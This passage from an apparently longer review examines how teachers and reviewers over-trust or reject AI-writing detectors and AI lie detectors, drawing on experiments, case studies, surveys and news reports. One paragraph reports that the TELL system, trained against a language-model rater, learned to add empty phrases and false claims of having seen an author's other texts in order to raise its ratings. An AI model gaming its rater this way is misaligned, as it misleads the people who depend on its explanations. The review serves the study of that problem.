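Teachers may also defer to a machine when they could easily see that it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work, a list that marked its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the work had either four correct answers and deserved 8 or one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers told a random subset of teachers that an AI had proposed the grade and told the rest that a colleague had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

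A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade. The table shows how far teachers were from the fair grade on average.

| Proposed grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less fully when they thought an AI had given them. After adjustment for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which the paper reports as a 22% increase. For lenient grades, the adjusted difference was −0.11 points, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes effects as large as the one for harsh grades. An analysis of all the teachers together did find that the AI label affected harsh and lenient grades differently.

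The teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the colleague, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The experiment supports the first half of this remark better than the second, because it didn't vary how much teachers distrusted the AI.

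Goulas and colleagues think teachers hesitate to correct a harsh AI because harshness makes it look competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The paper reports that teachers who saw a harsh grade rated the human colleague's ability above the AI's, but its analysis of causes interprets the AI label as raising perceived ability. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading the work, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit the grade they gave.

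The effect was strong among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, and close to zero among the others. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap. Still, a school would be unwise to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be best at catching a detector's mistakes.

Every proposed grade was wrong, so the experiment measured overreliance but not underreliance. Teachers who deferred to the AI's wrong grades might have deferred even more to correct ones, which would be a sign of good judgement. The marked list also made the fair grade easy to work out. A teacher with a flagged essay has no such list. She might defer to the detector more because she is unsure, or less because she relies on her own view of the student.

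### People who softened an accusation of lying

A study of lie detection suggests that people may resist a machine's confident accusations. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed each of 373 people ten short statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half of the statements contained lies. Each statement came with a judgement from a fictitious AI lie detector on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), where numbers further from zero meant greater confidence. Participants then marked their own judgement on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others, and they knew which figure applied.

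When the detector judged a statement to be a lie, participants placed their marks an average of 19 points closer to "truth" than the detector had, but when it judged a statement to be true, they moved only 5 points towards "lie". The detector's judgements were about 25 points from zero on average, so participants' marks must have averaged about −5 after a "lie" judgement, still slightly on the "lie" side, and about +20 after a "truth" judgement.

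This made their judgements worse. On its own, the more accurate detector separated lies from truths with an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw its results reached only 0.76. People with the less accurate detector reached 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's 0.54.

Participants' marks were further from the detector's when it was more confident, which is why the paper's title refers to "confident" accusations. This doesn't show that confidence put people off, because the gap would also grow for someone who ignored the detector. If she marked every statement at +20, she would be 25 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 65 points from a confident one at −45. The firmer finding is that participants leaned towards believing people.

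Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants held back partly because a false accusation has social consequences, but they did not measure this reluctance. The participants knew of no consequences for the people who wrote the statements. They may simply have believed that most people tell the truth and so misjudged the base rate in this study. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since people who thought they were better than the detector tended to depart from it further (a correlation of 0.34).

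### Which error to expect when the charge is AI writing

A flag on a student's essay resembles both a harsh grade and an accusation of lying. Teachers who treat it like a harsh grade will let too many wrong flags stand, which will harm innocent students, while those who treat it like an accusation will reject too many correct flags and miss students who used AI.

The two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. Goulas and colleagues compared grades from an AI with grades from a colleague, while Loconte and colleagues compared an AI's accusations with its favourable results. The Greek teachers also adjusted harsh grades in the student's favour, but by less when the grade came from an AI. A teacher could well be reluctant to act on any accusation of AI writing and still be less sceptical of one from a detector than of one from a colleague.

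Which tendency has more influence probably depends on what accepting the flag requires of the teacher. Letting a low grade stand takes no effort or confrontation, whereas a misconduct case means collecting evidence and facing the student, which should make teachers more reluctant. But many schools may allow something in between, such as quietly giving a lower mark for writing that seems generated. Teachers there could act on a wrong flag without having to defend it, so the result for harsh grades would be the better guide to their behavior.

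Teachers' beliefs about how many of their students use chatbots should also matter, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. A teacher who assumes that nearly all students write their own essays will need a lot of persuading that a flag is correct, while one who thinks half the class uses a chatbot may accept every flag.

Whether the teacher asked for the result may also matter. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see a lie detector's prediction were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it automatically. Similarly, a teacher who pastes one suspicious essay into a detector may be more likely to follow its accusation than a teacher whose plagiarism software scores every essay. But people who ask for a result may already be suspicious, and that suspicion, rather than the request, could explain why they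 follow the accusation.

An experiment could settle much of this by showing teachers "AI" and "human" results, half of them wrong, and attributing each to a detector or a colleague. Some teachers would decide whether to talk to the student, and others whether to open a misconduct case. If teachers defer to detectors that give harsh results, they should accept wrong "AI" results more often from the detector than from the colleague. If they are reluctant to accuse students, they should reject correct "AI" results more often when deciding whether to open a case than when deciding whether to talk to the student.

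## Case studies, surveys and reports from use

Case studies, surveys and news reports provide the evidence on how people use detectors outside controlled experiments. They can describe what experiments usually leave out, such as how a reviewer works through a hundred manuscripts or how an accused student behaves afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence on whether anyone's trust was justified.

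### An expert and the model that agreed with him

Besides their controlled study, Weng and colleagues describe two people using their system for spotting machine-written scientific abstracts. The first, whom they call P2, had more than ten years of research experience and 100 manuscripts to review. He was confident that he could recognise machine-written text, and he wanted to work faster and find evidence for his judgements. He went through the following steps:

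1. He looked at a map on which abstracts with similar features appear close together. He saw three clusters and took each to have a common origin. He then set the system to rank its four models mainly by how well they matched his labels in the current batch.
2. He labelled ten abstracts from one cluster without studying their features much.
3. The system showed him the models' labels, and Model 3 agreed with him on all ten. The features that contributed most were a low similarity between sentences and an unusual number of colons and quotation marks. P2 had already found the writing disconnected, and he agreed that abstracts rarely contain such punctuation.
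4. He picked more abstracts from the same cluster and applied Model 3's labels to the whole batch at once. He still checked each one, and he changed one label because of errors in meaning that the model had missed.
5. In the second cluster, Model 2 matched him best. Here he studied only the first abstracts closely before applying the model's labels to the others, and he finished the remaining manuscripts in the same way.

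The case shows that an expert can work through a large set of abstracts with this system without accepting everything it suggests. His one correction shows what a person can add, since he could see that a sentence made no sense, while the models worked from statistics such as punctuation counts. But Weng and colleagues don't report who wrote the 100 abstracts, so we can't tell whether his correction was right or how many wrong labels he accepted.

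P2 "gradually built trust" in Model 3, according to the paper, but it describes no case where the model changed his mind. He and Model 3 agreed on the whole first batch, and he kept his own view the one time they disagreed in the second. He labelled the first batch before seeing the models' answers, as in a two-stage experiment. In the second, he started from Model 3's labels and looked for mistakes, so even a complete log of his clicks from then on would not show what he would have decided alone.

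The model may also have matched P2 perfectly because the test was easy. Weng and colleagues say that clusters on this map typically contain text from similar language models. If all ten abstracts came from the same cluster, a model that labelled every text "machine" would also have matched P2 perfectly, and the batch would not have shown how either P2 or the model being tested judges human-written text.

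### Why a matching first guess proves little

How much P2 could learn from the match depends on how good his own labels were. Let $h$ be a user's accuracy and $p$ a model's. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share

$$p\,h + (1-p)(1-h)$$

of the texts. For a user who is only guessing, $h$ is 0.5 and the share is always 50%, however good the model is. The table shows how likely a good model and a poor one are to match all ten of a user's labels.

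| User's accuracy | 95% accurate model matches all ten | 60% accurate model matches all ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 0.4% | about 50 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.1% | about 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

A perfect match between a user's labels and the model's is strong evidence that the model is accurate if she is already excellent at recognizing AI text, and weak evidence otherwise. She can't learn from the match alone how good she is at this. If she trusts the model because it agrees with her, and then becomes surer of her labels because the model agrees with them, her reasoning is circular.

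Their mistakes are probably not independent either. Weng and colleagues asked twelve researchers which qualities separate human from machine-written abstracts, then chose features to measure many of those qualities. The models therefore respond to some of what such readers notice, including poor coherence. They were trained on texts of known origin, so they don't just reproduce the researchers' opinions. But P2 and the model could both wrongly label a disjointed human-written abstract full of colons as machine-written, and the system would count this as a match.

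Weng and colleagues treat human judgement as the "gold standard" where a task needs expertise or knowledge of the context. They also say that when no model matches the user's judgements well, the user may lack expertise. The same doubt should apply when a model matches them perfectly. A journal could avoid this problem by ranking the models on abstracts of known origin, such as ones it published before language models could write them, mixed with some it generated itself.

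### A novice who drew general rules

The second reviewer, P6, had less experience and 40 manuscripts, and he hoped to learn from the models. He grouped the abstracts by the features that had most influenced the models, and he ranked the models mainly by their agreement with his labels over all earlier batches. After several batches, only Model 4 matched his labels reasonably well, at 80%. The researchers had trained it on text from all three generators.

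P6 then studied Model 4's explanations. In a cluster of mostly machine-written abstracts, word count mattered most, and certain kinds of words were unusually rare. In a cluster of mostly human-written ones, writing style contributed most. He concluded that machine-written abstracts are shorter and less detailed, and that human-written ones differ in specificity and formality.

The rule about length may reflect the researchers' request for a "short abstract". The rule about style goes further than the explanation did. The style feature is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. P6 saw it as a dot on a chart among dots for other abstracts, most of them written by humans. Such a chart can show that a text resembles human writing, but not that it does so because of its formality. According to the researchers' list, none of the features measured specificity.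 P6 may have got the idea of specificity from reading the abstracts, or from the earlier design study, in which participants rated abstracts for specificity and style. People can think they learned something from a detector's explanation when they supplied much of it themselves.

About a fifth of the labels P6 gave to abstracts differed from Model 4's. Those abstracts would have been the most useful to read about, but the account omits how he settled the differences and which labels were right. Nobody repeated either review without the explanations, so the two cases can't show that the explanations improved decisions.

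Evidence of this kind is common for mixed-initiative systems, in which people and software share a task and either can take the next step. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 papers that presented such systems for analysing data with charts. Seventeen relied on interviews with potential users. Many included case studies, which the reviewers describe as hypothetical narratives of how a system might help. Only eight compared the joint system with a person or a machine working alone, although ten had justified their design by saying it would be more accurate than the machine alone.

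By that standard, Weng and colleagues did better than most, because their controlled study included conditions without the models and without the abstracts. Monadjemi and colleagues expect that, as AI improves, researchers will increasingly have to show that people working with AI do better than the AI alone. Developers of AI-text detectors already have to show this, since the strongest detectors outperform most readers.

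### TELL and the problem with convincing reasons

Creo and Ranganath built TELL so that users could judge its evidence for themselves, but they evaluated it without users. In the comparison described earlier, five language models each ranked six comments per article, one from TELL and five from human experts, by how convincing they were. The models preferred TELL's comment to the human ones 72.3% of the time overall, with individual models ranging from 66.3% to 78.3%. Creo and Ranganath first had the human comments rewritten in TELL's style so that the models would not simply favour text that sounds like a language model.

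This was a sensible precaution, but the ranking still doesn't measure how well the explanations help people judge when to trust a verdict. The judges did not know who had written each article and were told not to assume an answer, so a convincing case for a wrong verdict counted in TELL's favour as much as one for a right verdict. The next table compares two invented detectors, each right 90% of the time.

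| | Comments preferred when the detector is right | When it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Detector B | 58% | 20% | 54% |

Detector A would win the contest, but a teacher would be better off with Detector B, whose reasons look weak when it is wrong. Creo and Ranganath know who wrote the 200 articles, so they could calculate the two rates separately. The results would still describe language models rather than teachers, but the calculation would be an easy first check.

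TELL was trained using another language model's ratings of how credible its reasons were, which creates a similar problem. At one stage TELL added "this is a very common strong AI sign" to its reasons, which raised the ratings without adding information. Some of its reasons also included claims to have seen the author's punctuation in other texts. Creo and Ranganath changed the rater's instructions to discourage this. TELL also learned to put a number beside each passage that predicts the rater's rating of the reason. A user who sees 0.90 could easily take it for a 90% chance that the passage points to the right author.

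Some of the published examples of TELL's output show how checking a reason can mislead. In one, a paragraph about a poem says that a line about locking a door shows "openness and trust". TELL labels the paragraph as AI-generated and gives the contradiction as a reason. A teacher can easily confirm the contradiction, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the paragraph, because students misread poems too. In another example, TELL correctly labels the opening of the first Harry Potter novel as human, but one of its reasons is a missing full stop after "Dudley", where the sentence actually continues. A reader who noticed this mistake might reject the correct label.

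Creo and Ranganath trained TELL to mark signs of both human and AI authorship in the same text, to limit the risk that explanations anchor people to wrong answers. The exam-question study found weak evidence that a similar approach, giving arguments for and against, did somewhat better. No study has tested TELL's two-sided marks with real users, so we don't know whether they reduce anchoring.

### How many teachers use detectors

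The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, surveyed about 800 teachers of grades 6 to 12 about the 2024–25 school year. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 43% regularly used a detector to check whether students' work was AI-generated. Another 27% had tried one but did not use it regularly. Press reports often give 43% as the share of teachers who used a detector at all, but that share is closer to 70%.

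An earlier survey by the same organisation put regular use at 39%, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Laird and colleagues write that detectors play a growing role, but the four-point rise could be due to chance alone if the earlier survey was about as large. They also found that 71% of teachers thought student use of AI had given them the extra burden of checking whether work was a student's own.

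Many of these teachers have had little help deciding what to do when a detector flags a student's work. In the earlier survey, two-thirds said their school had given them no guidance on how to respond when they suspected a student of using AI in ways that were not allowed. Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, reports that most American states have now published guidance on AI in schools, but that little of it includes concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating.

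The surveys provide less evidence about how often detectors lead to false accusations. In the earlier one, a fifth of students said that they or someone they knew had faced an accusation of cheating with AI that came without proof or later turned out to be wrong. The share of students wrongly accused could be much lower, because many students may know about the same accusation. If students in five classes of 25 knew everyone in their own class and nobody in the others, a single accusation would lead 25 of the 125 students, or 20%, to answer yes, although only 0.8% had been accused. The question also combines innocent students with students whose guilt nobody could prove, and some of the accusations may not have involved a detector.

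### What reported accusations add

The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, who received a zero after a detector flagged her paper in October 2023. She said she had only used Grammarly, a writing tool that the university recommended. The misconduct and appeals process lasted six months, and she lost a scholarship because of the lower grade. Her case shows how hard it can be to say whether a flag is wrong. If Grammarly had changed her wording, the detector might have picked up real traces of software in a paper that was still her own work.

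In a second case, Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, said teachers had wrongly accused her of using AI on three assignments in two classes. NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) reports that after a meeting about one assignment, the teacher no longer believed she had used AI. This account is second-hand, because the school district declined to make the teacher available. If it is accurate, the case would count as an accepted error if a researcher recorded the teacher's first reaction, but as a successful correction if the researcher recorded the final decision. Neither report describes what evidence the detector displayed, so we can't tell from these cases whether an explanation made the accusation more or less likely.

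Detectors also affect people who never see the results. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors before handing it in, according to NPR. Education Week reports that Harvard researchers interviewed 31 teenagers between April and June 2026, and some said they deliberately did worse on assignments to avoid a false accusation. The group is too small to show how common this is. But if many students edit their work until detectors no longer flag it, error rates measured on older essays may no longer apply.

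### Why these sources can't give an overreliance rate

Surveys of teachers don't count a detector's wrong results or how many of them teachers accepted. Teachers couldn't supply these numbers, because they seldom learn who wrote an essay. Education Week notes that teachers often can't prove that a student used AI, and that students struggle to prove they didn't. The outcome of a misconduct case doesn't reliably show who wrote the essay either, because an innocent student may accept a penalty to end a months-long process and a guilty one may be cleared after denying everything.

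News reports have the further problem that most errors never reach a reporter.

| The detector's mistake | What the teacher does | Who is likely to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Says "AI" about a human text | Accepts it | The student, if she contests it |
| Says "AI" about a human text | Overrules it | Usually nobody |
| Says "human" about an AI text | Accepts it | Nobody, unless the student confesses |
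| Says "human" about an AI text | Overrules it | Perhaps the school, if it opens a case |

News stories don't show how often teachers accept a detector's wrong flags, because reporters hear mostly about the ones teachers accepted. Suppose that detectors wrongly flag 90 essays in each of two school districts. Teachers accept 9 of the flags (10%) in one district and 60 (67%) in the other, but in each district three families contact a newspaper. The public would read three similar stories from each district.

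Detector companies hold far larger records, but these lack the same information. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026) covers 33 million submissions from American colleges and universities between October 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 19.4% had an AI writing score above 80%, compared with 9.8% in the UK and 10.2% in Australia. The title implies that the scores measure what students did, but they are the detector's output, and the company did not know who wrote the texts.

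The American figure amounts to about 6.4 million submissions. If one in 1,000 human-written submissions scored above 80%, up to 33,000 of the 6.4 million would be false positives. Nearly all the high scores would then be right, but the instructor's reaction would still matter a great deal to tens of thousands of wrongly flagged students. The release does not report how instructors reacted to any of the scores.

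A school could record each flag, what the teacher thought beforehand and what she did next. Many schools would struggle to do this because they don't know when their teachers use a detector. In the Ostovitz case, the district told NPR that it does not pay for detection software and advises teachers not to rely on it, but the teacher had used a detector independently.
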